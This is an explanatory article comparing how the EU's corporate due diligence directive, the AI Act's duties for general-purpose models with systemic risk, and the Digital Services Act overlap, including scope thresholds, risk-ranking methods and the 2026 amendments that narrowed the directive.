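# How the EU's corporate due diligence directive overlaps with AI Act and Digital Services Act duties on systemic risk

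## What the three laws require and of whom

Three European Union laws require large companies to look for and reduce harm they may cause. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) applies to very large companies in almost any industry and concerns human rights and the environment. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence and places special duties on companies that develop the most capable models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services, with extra duties for the platforms and search engines with the most users.

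One company can be subject to all three laws. Alphabet, for example, earns many billions of euros in the EU, develops the Gemini models, and runs Google Search and YouTube. Lawyers disagree about whether such a company must meet the duties in all three or whether the more specific law displaces the more general one. People also disagree about whether rules attached to AI models or to the companies that develop them protect better against catastrophic AI risk. This is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable irreversible harm, including through loss of human control. Both disputes depend a good deal on whom the laws cover and from when, and lawmakers changed some of those details in 2026.

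### The due diligence directive

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for its harm to people's rights. The CSDDD, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), requires very large companies to carry out this process and extends it to the environment. Because it is a directive, member states must write its content into national law, and companies' duties come from those national laws.

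The due diligence directive covers only large companies, and lawmakers raised its size thresholds in February 2026. A company formed in the EU is in scope if it averaged more than 5,000 employees and had a net worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion in its last financial year. A company formed elsewhere is in scope if its turnover within the EU exceeded €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employs. A parent company is also in scope if its group as a whole meets the thresholds. Franchisors and licensors have lower thresholds of €75 million in royalties and €275 million in turnover. The directive applies only after a company has met the conditions for two consecutive financial years, so a developer whose sales have only recently passed the threshold is not yet covered.

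The staff test applies only to EU companies, so an American AI developer with 3,000 employees and €2 billion of sales in the EU is in scope, while a French developer with the same staff and sales is not. This odd result can arise in AI because a company with a few thousand employees can bring in billions.

The directive requires a company in scope to examine its own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of the business partners in its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain covers partners whose work goes into the company's goods or services, from extracting raw materials and manufacturing parts to designing and developing the product or service itself. Downstream, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf, and it excludes products under export control once the authorities have authorised the export.

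For an AI developer, the upstream half would include the makers of its chips and the firms that label its training data. Customers who build the model into their own software, or who use it to do harm, are hard to fit into the downstream half because they usually distribute nothing on the developer's behalf, and the wording of that half refers to products but not services. The developer's choices in designing and releasing the model, however, are part of its own operations.

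Articles 7 to 16 set out the company's due diligence duties. Under Article 7, the company consults its employees, writes a due diligence policy with a code of conduct, and builds the policy into its risk management. Article 8 requires it to look for "adverse impacts", the directive's term for harm to people or the environment that results from a breach of the rights, prohibitions and obligations in its Annex. The company first carries out a scoping exercise, using only reasonably available information, to identify the general areas where harm is most likely and would be most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth. During that assessment, it may question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information another way.

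The text now in force does not limit this search to a company's direct business partners. A company may start with areas that involve those partners, but only where the harm in several areas is equally likely or equally severe. Older commentary can mislead on this point. *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a short comparison from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, describes a Commission proposal of February 2025 that would have confined due diligence to direct partners unless the company had plausible information about harm further down the supply chain.

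Where a company cannot deal with everything at once, Article 9 tells it to rank the impacts by severity and likelihood. Articles 10 and 11 cover harm that may happen and harm that is already happening, with much the same tools for each:

- an action plan with deadlines and indicators
- contractual assurances from business partners, with checks on whether they comply
- investment in facilities or processes
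- changes to the company's own strategy and operations, including how it buys, designs and distributes
- support for small suppliers

If these fail, the company must, as a last resort, stop extending its dealings with the partner concerned. It must also suspend the relationship where the governing law allows, unless it can reasonably expect suspension to do manifestly more harm than it prevents. Throughout, the directive requires "appropriate measures", meaning measures that can address the harm effectively, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available to the company, so a company can comply and still have harm in its supply chain.

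Article 12 requires a company to remedy harm that it caused alone or jointly, by putting the affected people as nearly as possible in the position they would have been in without the harm. Article 13 requires it to consult stakeholders when it assesses impacts, draws up action plans and chooses remedies. Under Article 14, it must also run a complaints procedure for affected people, their representatives and trade unions. Article 15 requires the company to review all its measures at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change or when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the measures no longer work. Under Article 16, it must publish a yearly statement unless EU accounting law already requires it to report on sustainability.

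An EU company answers to the national authority of the member state where it has its registered office. A non-EU company answers to the authority of the member state where it has a branch. If it has no EU branch, or has branches in several member states, it answers to the authority of the state where it earned most of its EU turnover. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 26 July 2029. The yearly statements are required for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2030.

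### The AI Act and its most capable models

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies to companies directly. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished applications that people and businesses use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides these systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications. Its duties on systemic risk are in a separate chapter, which covers the models that underlie many applications.

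A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts any model that was trained with more than 10^23 computing operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model or commissions it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 of the Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers wherever they are based.

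The European Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model through a programming interface or as a free download. The term also covers internal use that is essential to a product or service the company offers to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original.

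All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

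According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic.

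The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. In the notification, it may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so arguing does not delay them.

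The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust it when necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. A fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. Their providers also have an increasingly strong case for an exemption, because their models are compared with the most advanced models of the day.

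Article 55 puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

1. **Evaluation.** It must test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
2. **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
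3. **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, together with possible corrective measures.
4. **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The article gives little detail on how to do any of this. Until European standards exist, providers may rely on the code of practice for general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

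The Code's chapter on safety and security describes a cycle that begins with a Safety and Security Framework, in which the provider sets out how it will handle systemic risk across its models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Framework also has to describe who in the company is responsible for what. For each model, the provider then identifies the systemic risks and analyses them by evaluating the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.

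After the analysis, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with criteria it wrote into its Framework beforehand. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the analysis. Mitigation covers both the model's behaviour and its security, including protection against theft of its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The provider records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office. Letting providers set their own acceptance criteria is one of the more contested features of the system.

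These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

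### The Digital Services Act and the largest platforms

The DSA, also a regulation, is the oldest of the three laws and entered into force in November 2022, according to europeansources.info. Its duties on systemic risk apply to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must first designate a service that reaches this threshold, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the provider. The first designations came in April 2023.

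Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the provider of a designated service has to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of the service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. It does so at least once a year, and also before it introduces any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article sorts the risks into four groups:

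- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing

Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires the provider to take proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. An independent auditor checks the assessment and the measures every year under Article 37. The Commission alone enforces these duties, with advice from a board of national regulators.

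The four groups are very broad, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that this gives companies wide discretion over what counts as a risk. Its main example is disinformation. Articles 34 and 35 don't contain the word, yet regulators and experts now treat disinformation as a central systemic risk, and an official code of conduct has covered it since February 2025. Researchers, officials and campaigners developed that reading over years, drawing partly on examples in the law's recitals. Companies and regulators will have to work out in a similar way what the four groups mean for AI chatbots and image generators inside large platforms.

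### The three laws compared

| | CSDDD | AI Act (models with systemic risk) | DSA (very large platforms and search engines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object of the duties** | The company, its subsidiaries and its chain of activities | The AI model | The online service |
| **Trigger** | EU firms: over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion worldwide turnover. Other firms: over €1.5 billion EU turnover | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 training operations) or a Commission decision | At least 45 million monthly EU users, plus designation |
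| **Steps** | Policy, assessment, prioritisation, prevention or ending of harm, remediation, consultation, complaints, monitoring, public statement | Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Risk assessment, mitigation, independent audit |
| **Frequency** | Policy review every 24 months; full review every 5 years or after significant change; yearly statement | No fixed interval in Article 55; incident reports without undue delay | Every year, and before new functions with a likely critical impact |
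| **Supervisor** | National authorities | Commission, through the AI Office | Commission, with advice from national regulators |
| **Start date** | 26 July 2029; statements for financial years from 2030 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | Four months after designation; first designations in April 2023 |

Whether a company is covered depends mostly on its staff and sales under the CSDDD, on computing operations under the AI Act, and on user numbers under the DSA. None of these numbers measures harm. BIICL describes the DSA's approach as a presumption of risk based on platform size and adds that this simplification is contested. Much the same objection applies to the AI Act's computing threshold. The three measures also cover different companies. A supermarket chain with 100,000 employees comes under only the CSDDD, while a 300-person start-up with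 one of the world's most capable models comes under only the AI Act until its sales or user numbers grow.

The difference in frequency matters more for AI than for most industries. Five years is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months. The CSDDD requires an earlier review after a "significant change", and a major new model might well count, but the directive does not define the phrase.

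### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The AI Act and the DSA use the term "systemic risk" differently. The AI Act's definition requires the risk to come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and to be able to spread at scale. The DSA does not define the term but lists four groups of harm, with the risk arising from how a particular service works and what people do with it.

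Suppose a video platform's recommendation algorithm steers teenagers towards clips about self-harm. This is a systemic risk under the DSA but not under the AI Act, because a ranking algorithm is not a general-purpose model. Suppose instead that a language model gives a small group expert help in making a dangerous pathogen. This fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk well. The DSA applies only if the model is part of a designated service, whose provider would then have to consider the danger as a risk to public health or public security.

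Both meanings can apply at once when a general-purpose model runs inside a very large platform, or when an AI system has enough users to qualify as a very large platform or search engine itself. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the AI Act, addresses this case in recital 32. The recital makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI systems, while the AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. It also allows authorities to use information from proceedings under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

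The CSDDD bases its duties on adverse impacts rather than systemic risk. An adverse impact can be harm to one person, and harm to a single human life can be enough to make it "severe" under the directive. The scale of the harm affects which impacts a company must address first. The death of one worker at a supplier's factory therefore falls under the CSDDD, but would hardly ever be a systemic risk under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

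### Full overlap from 2029

As of December 2026, a company with both a designated platform and a model with systemic risk has duties under the DSA and the AI Act, and the Commission supervises it under both. The CSDDD adds no legal duties until 26 July 2029, when the company will also have to carry out due diligence across its whole business, supervised by a national authority that may have little experience with AI.

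Evidence of how the three laws work together will take even longer to emerge. A company whose financial year is the calendar year has until the end of 2031 to publish its first statement under the CSDDD, and the Commission's report on the directive's effectiveness is due by 26 July of that year. Until then, arguments about how the laws fit together have to rest on their wording and on experience with similar laws. BIICL has called on the Commission to clarify which of the three contains the more extensive and specific duties. The Commission could do so in the due diligence guidelines that the directive requires it to issue by 26 July 2027.

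## The case for human rights due diligence as the common method

Digital-rights groups, scholars of business and human rights, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, want companies to meet these duties through human rights due diligence. Most have argued this only for the DSA, but the OECD has since matched the process to the AI Act and the CSDDD as well. If the process fits all three laws, a company could do most of the work once and report the relevant parts to each supervisor.

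The human rights due diligence process comes from two documents. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, apply to companies of every size and industry. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises contain the same process and extend it to subjects such as the environment, bribery and consumer interests. Neither document legally binds companies, though governments have committed to promoting the OECD Guidelines.

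### How the method works

The OECD (2026), in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, divides the process into six steps and lists the related articles of each law:

| Step | CSDDD | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build due diligence into policies and management | 7 | 9, 17 | 14, 45 |
| 2. Identify and assess harm | 8, 9 | 9, 55 | 34 |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | 10, 11 | 9, 50, 55 | 35 |
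| 4. Track the results | 14, 15 | 9, 55, 60, 72 | 37 |
| 5. Report on what was done | 16 | 13, 53, 55 | 42 |
| 6. Remedy harm | 12 | none | 14 |

The OECD warns that these articles are related but not equivalent. The CSDDD follows the due diligence steps closely. The AI Act's column is weaker than it looks, because most of the articles in it concern AI systems, and only Articles 53 and 55 concern general-purpose models. Under remedy, the OECD found nothing to list from the AI Act and only the article on a platform's terms and conditions from the DSA.

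Most of what is distinctive about the method lies in the second step. As under the CSDDD, a company first scopes its whole business and then examines the most dangerous areas in depth. For each harm it asks how it is involved, and there are three possible answers. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the official guide to the principles, gives examples of each:

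- A company causes harm through its own activities, like a restaurant that routinely discriminates against some of its customers.
- It contributes to harm when it helps or pushes someone else to do it. An internet company does this if it gives a government data about users and the government prosecutes dissidents with it.
- It is linked to harm when it has done neither, but a business partner does harm connected with its products. A clothing retailer is linked to child labour if a supplier breaks its contract and passes embroidery on to children working at home.

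A company that causes harm must stop and provide a remedy. One that contributes to harm must end its contribution, help remedy the harm, and use its leverage (its power to change what others do) to reduce any remaining harm. One that is linked to harm only through a business relationship does not have to provide a remedy, but it must still use its leverage. If it has none and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship.

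Which category applies depends heavily on what the company could foresee. In an OECD example, a developer sells a firm software that monitors workers' mood and messages. The firm has a record of unlawful union busting and uses the software to identify and dismiss organisers. The developer contributes to the harm because it built the product without enough safeguards and sold it to a customer with that record. If a university instead gets the software for a study of productivity and secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, the developer has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect this.

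When a company cannot deal with every harm at once, it ranks them by severity. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (any limits on restoring people to their earlier position). A harm can be severe on one of these alone. Money counts as restoration only if it returns people to that position. The company addresses the most severe harms first but remains responsible for the rest.

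### What supporters expect to gain

*Towards Meaningful Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments Under the DSA*, a paper by the digital-rights group Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, applies the three kinds of involvement to Article 34 of the DSA. Under its reading, a platform causes harm when it wrongly removes someone's post, contributes to harm when it helps incitement to violence spread, and is linked to harm when police search the platform for their own purposes. The risk assessment would cover all three, as well as harm to people who do not use the service, such as members of a minority whom users incite others to attack. The platform would have to map the effects on every right before choosing priorities. This approach has some legal support, since recital 47 of the DSA refers to the Guiding Principles.

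A common method might also stop companies from describing the same harm differently in different reports. Di Stefano (2026), in *The DSA as a Human Rights Due Diligence Instrument*, compares two reports by Meta. In its DSA report, Meta lists hate speech under elections and gender-based violence but not under fundamental rights. In its human rights report, it treats hate speech as a risk to several rights, including equality and freedom of expression. Di Stefano proposes that platforms first assess all harm to rights and then identify which risks are systemic. This classification would help them choose countermeasures without lowering the priority of other harms.

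The Oversight Board's *Why Freedom of Expression Must Be the Centerpiece of Systemic Risk Assessments* adds that platforms borrow their criteria from many fields, including finance and climate modelling, so outsiders cannot compare the results. The Board wants all platforms to use the Guiding Principles and to judge countermeasures by the test that international law applies to limits on speech: a clear rule, a legitimate aim, and no more restriction than the aim requires. The Board has a stake in this proposal, because it already uses the test in all its cases and offers its own data on appeals as evidence. Still, Article 35 of the DSA asks for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures without saying how to judge them, and the Board's test would help judge whether a measure is reasonable and proportionate.

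The Guiding Principles also require a company to consult the people it may harm when it assesses risk. The OECD wants this consultation to be two-way and to take place before major decisions, and suggests that people could help discuss a product's purpose, choose its data or test it. The CSDDD has an article on consultation, but the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act do not include it. For the DSA, *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* goes further, proposing that civil society refine the standards over repeated rounds of assessment. It argues that the Commission should not set those standards because it is directly bound to respect freedom of expression.

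The OECD concedes that consultation has practical limits. A company with hundreds of AI systems cannot consult people about every one at every stage, and consultation on a single product may be practical only where the risk is high.

### A rare, irreversible harm under each method

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA. The chatbot uses the company's own model, which has systemic risk under the AI Act, and the company is large enough to fall under the CSDDD. Its staff estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model will help someone start an outbreak that kills a million people. They are also almost certain that the chatbot will falsely accuse several thousand people of crimes, a harm that the company can mostly put right with corrections and compensation.

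Under the UN method, the outbreak takes priority because it is greater in scale and scope and harder to remedy. The UN guide states that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the OECD notes in its glossary, but it does not specify how to combine them. Many companies score each from 1 to 5 and multiply. The outbreak would get 1 × 5 = 5 and the false accusations perhaps 5 × 2 = 10, so the accusations would come first. But this ranking results from the five-point scale, which cannot show how much worse a million deaths are than one. With the actual estimates, the outbreak has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, and almost anyone would rank it first.

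For catastrophes, carefully multiplying probability by severity will often give the same order as ranking by severity. The orders differ when the probability is tiny. If the chance of the outbreak were one in a billion, the expected toll would be a thousandth of a death a year and the outbreak would drop far down the list, but the UN rule would still keep it near the top. This seems to me a weakness of the rule, because people can imagine endless remote catastrophes. The rule works better for rare harm to a few people, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chatbot talks a user into suicide, which a calculation of totals would easily miss.

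The OECD's version of the method is less strict than the UN's. When one potential harm is grave but unlikely and another is less serious but likely, the OECD expects the company to monitor both and respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time, based on severity and likelihood together. The CSDDD also ranks harms by severity and likelihood. Supporters who cite the UN and OECD documents as one method therefore have to choose between them on this point.

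The DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) likewise requires platforms to consider severity and probability, but Article 34 has no rule for weighing one against the other. Under the Code of Practice, the company need not rank the two dangers. The false accusations would probably not count as a systemic risk, and the company would compare the risk of the outbreak with its own acceptance criteria.

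The methods differ more over what the company may do next. Under the UN method, the company would be contributing to the outbreak, because someone else would start it with the model's help, and the company would have to prevent that contribution. After its own tests, it could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. It could not justify the deaths by pointing to diseases the model helps to cure, because the UN guide rules out offsetting harm to rights in one area with benefits in another. It could also never provide a full remedy to people who had died.

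Under Commitment 4 of the Code (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the company may keep developing, selling or using the model if its own criteria allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of the outbreak. Otherwise it must make the model safer or hold it back.

Article 35 of the DSA sets no level of risk at which the company must switch the chatbot off, but it requires the company to consider how its countermeasures affect fundamental rights. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) repeats this point. Blocking every question about viruses would keep students and doctors from lawful information, so a filter aimed at laboratory instructions would be easier to defend. The CSDDD requires "appropriate measures", which can include redesigning the model but may leave some of the risk in place.

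### Accepting risks to other people

The Code's acceptance decision is hard to reconcile with a rights-based approach. In ordinary risk management, an organisation may choose to accept a risk. The risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, for example, lists acceptance among the possible responses. The OECD defines treating a risk as ceasing, preventing or mitigating it, and leaves acceptance out. The reason is that a company can sensibly accept a risk to its own money, but the people who would die in an outbreak never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the model. CELE, an Argentine research centre that the Oversight Board quotes, warns that risk-based regulation sidelines rights and encourages "symbolic compliance".

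Any company that releases a capable model accepts some chance that people will misuse it. The UN guide allows for this risk, since it calls for companies to prevent harm or at least reduce it as far as possible. The OECD calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" rather than of perfection. It also recommends thresholds for risk tolerance and lets companies consider a system's benefits when they choose safeguards.

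The Code at least requires a developer to write down its risk limit in advance and explain its reasoning to the AI Office, whereas a company could publish a long due diligence statement without revealing how much risk remains. The rights argument is therefore more convincing as an objection to developers setting their own limits than as an objection to having limits.

### What the OECD asks of developers

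The OECD's guidance for AI is voluntary, and the OECD itself warns against using it as a blueprint for legal compliance. Its advice to developers is fairly concrete all the same:

- During development, consider dangers such as theft of the model and misuse by the company's own staff. If the company doubts that it can train a safe model at the planned size, it could train a smaller or weaker one.
- Before release, let testers attack the system, secure the model's weights, and agree on who will respond if something goes wrong.
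- Release the system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in, and consider checking customers' identities, limiting use or removing features.
- After release, monitor the system, share information about incidents, and set a high bar for bringing back a model that has proved harmful.
- Where significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, stop development and deployment until the company can manage the risks sufficiently.

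The last item would not help much with the outbreak, although it sounds strict. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is never imminent, and once the harm is happening it is too late to prevent it. The Code's criteria could stop the release earlier if the developer had set them low enough.

OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from a network of civil society groups, criticizes the final text for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not go out of date. The guidance includes some examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, among them chemical, biological and nuclear ones, but it does not specify which abilities developers should test for or which results should cause alarm.

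### Capabilities nobody has seen before

The main objection to the method, which follows from this gap, is that it was designed for factories, mines and suppliers, where the abuses are well known and the difficulty is to find and stop them. Many of the sources that the OECD recommends are records of past harm, such as court cases, incident databases and reports by campaigners. Its examples of a likely harm also rely on past reports, such as many reports that people have misused similar systems, or a fifth of a chatbot's users reporting violent content. No such record exists for a capability that no earlier model had. Consulting the people at risk does not fill the gap either, because an outbreak, for example, could affect anyone, and very few people can judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work.

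Supporters can reply that the method has always covered future harms as well as past abuses. The United Nations principles call for an assessment before a product launch, and they allow a company to turn to independent experts where it cannot consult affected people directly. Under the OECD Guidelines, which governments updated in 2023, companies that develop new technology should anticipate the harm it may do. Under the UN rule on low probability, a company also cannot dismiss a danger merely because it seems unlikely. Due diligence can also use tests developed elsewhere. The OECD recommends adversarial testing and lists Article 55 of the AI Act under the second step of due diligence.

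The reply shows that the method covers new capabilities, but it still lacks a test for them. The OECD names techniques for shaping a model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, but developers cannot use these to find out whether a model can help to design a pathogen. The Code comes closer to providing a test, because under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) developers evaluate a model throughout its life, and will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

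For an untried capability, a developer would have to measure the danger with the AI Act's tools and use due diligence to decide whom to consult, who is responsible and what it owes to anyone it harms. The case for a single method is much stronger for the social harms the DSA covers, because platforms have years of complaints and incidents to learn from.

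## The case for fewer overlapping duties

Even with a common method, a company would have duties under three laws and answer to more than one supervisor. Business groups and, since 2025, the European Commission have argued for cutting the duties themselves. They reason that laws that make sense individually can together cost companies more than they add in protection. Their argument has already led the EU to shrink the CSDDD and delay parts of the AI Act.

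### The argument from cost

Much of the argument's political force comes from *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in 2024. Legal Dive quotes Draghi's count of "around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators" in digital networks across the member states. In Lawfare's summary, Draghi thinks such laws hinder innovation because they dictate business practices to prevent future risks. The CSDDD, the AI Act's rules on systemic risk and the DSA all take this approach.

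Draghi also criticises due diligence directly, calling the EU's framework for sustainability reporting and due diligence "a major source of regulatory burden" in a sentence quoted by the law firm Travers Smith. In the same sentence, he blames a lack of guidance about complex rules and how the various laws interact.

For the three laws compared here, the missing guidance is a stronger complaint than the number of regulators. The 270 regulators average about ten for each of the 27 member states, and the Commission alone enforces the systemic risk duties in both the AI Act and the DSA. From 2029, a company under all three laws will usually also deal with one national due diligence authority. That is a manageable number of supervisors, but the company still has to work out which assessment counts for which law.

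BusinessEurope, the federation of national employers' groups, has argued hardest for fewer overlapping duties. Its *Mapping of regulatory burden* (2025) reports that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and that 55% of small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge. Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope puts forward proposals to reduce bureaucratic burden of 68 legislative texts* reports that the federation wants to lighten the CSDDD, among other laws.

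A BusinessEurope analysis of 13 EU laws, cited in Bocconi University's *Regulatory maze*, found 169 duplicate requirements. About 11% of these, or roughly 19, included inconsistencies. *Regulatory maze* adds that companies with several regulators may prioritize the ones they can influence most. This gives people who care only about safety a reason to worry about overlap too, since a developer could focus on satisfying the most lenient supervisor.

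### What the figures measure

None of these figures measures what a company spends to meet all three sets of risk duties. The BusinessEurope percentages reflect what companies think of regulation in general, and small firms are mostly outside the CSDDD and the DSA's rules for very large services, though they may still be affected when a large customer sends them questionnaires. The count of duplicates shows that several laws require the same work but not how long that work takes, and the count comes from an organisation that campaigns for lighter rules.

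The closest cost estimate is for a different law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which requires companies to publish sustainability data. Impakter reports that Draghi cites CSRD compliance costs starting at €150,000 for unlisted companies, which is 0.01% of the €1.5 billion in turnover at which the CSDDD now begins to apply. Finding and preventing harm could cost far more than reporting on it, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of due diligence. It does show why paperwork is a stronger argument for reducing duties on small companies than on the very large ones that fall under all three laws.

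Legal research gives better evidence that the AI Act and the DSA overlap. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that very large platforms and search engines may have to assess risk under both laws at once, especially when they offer a general-purpose model through their service. They argue that many of the duties can reasonably be justified in isolation, but that problems arise when duplicative, inconsistent or unclear requirements apply to the same company at the same time.

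Their study does not cover the CSDDD. It suggests that the burden may be heaviest for small firms and start-ups, while many multinationals can absorb it more easily. On that reasoning, a company like Alphabet needs relief least, even though it has the most overlapping duties.

Graux and colleagues propose starting with joint guidance from regulators and mutual recognition of assessments, so that work done for one law counts under another. They would consolidate the laws themselves only in the long run. Their ideal system would have common rules for all digital products and services instead of a separate AI Act. But they accept that AI can justify specific rules, because its behaviour is hard to predict and responsibility for harm is spread among developers, manufacturers and users.

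The European Commission reached a milder conclusion about the DSA in its *Report on application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (DSA)* (2025), which calls it "highly complementary" to other EU laws but also notes the growing complexity of the rules. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the assessment drew on a contractor's study and other submissions. The Commission also received survey answers from 21 platforms, 56 authorities and 20 civil society groups. Twenty-one platforms are too few to estimate costs across the industry, but their answers can still show where companies face conflicting rules.

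### Omnibus I: fewer companies and lighter due diligence

In February 2025 the Commission proposed its first "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once. EUbusiness' *EU simplification omnibus to cut sustainability red tape* reports that the Commission aims to cut administrative burden by at least 25% overall and 35% for small and medium-sized firms. One of the packages, Omnibus I, covered both sustainability reporting and the CSDDD.

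The Commission's proposal would have kept the CSDDD's size thresholds but, according to the International Bar Association's *Europe’s regulatory overhaul*, limited due diligence to direct business partners. Lawmakers instead kept due diligence beyond direct partners and removed many companies from the law's scope.

Getting there took a year. In April 2025 lawmakers passed a separate directive that postponed the first deadlines while they negotiated. The Lisbon Council's *More Environmental Protection, Less Reporting Burden* (2026) describes considerable conflict between EU institutions and between political parties. Parliament adopted its position on 16 December 2025 and the Council approved the text on 24 February 2026. The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which changed the CSDDD as follows:

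| | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| **EU companies covered** | Over 1,000 employees and over €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| **Other companies covered** | Over €450 million EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion EU turnover |
| **First search for harm** | Mapping of the company's operations, subsidiaries and partners | Scoping exercise that uses only reasonably available information |
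| **Regular review** | Every year | Every five years |
| **Climate transition plan** | Required | Deleted |
| **Duties begin** | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 for all companies |

The amending directive does not estimate how many companies the higher thresholds remove from scope. The Commission had estimated that the 2024 text would cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 from elsewhere. Recital 37 justifies the higher thresholds on the grounds that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers, the greatest impact and the most resources. It also quotes Draghi on regulatory burden but omits his point about missing guidance. The directive addresses that point elsewhere by requiring the Commission to issue general guidelines two years before the duties begin.

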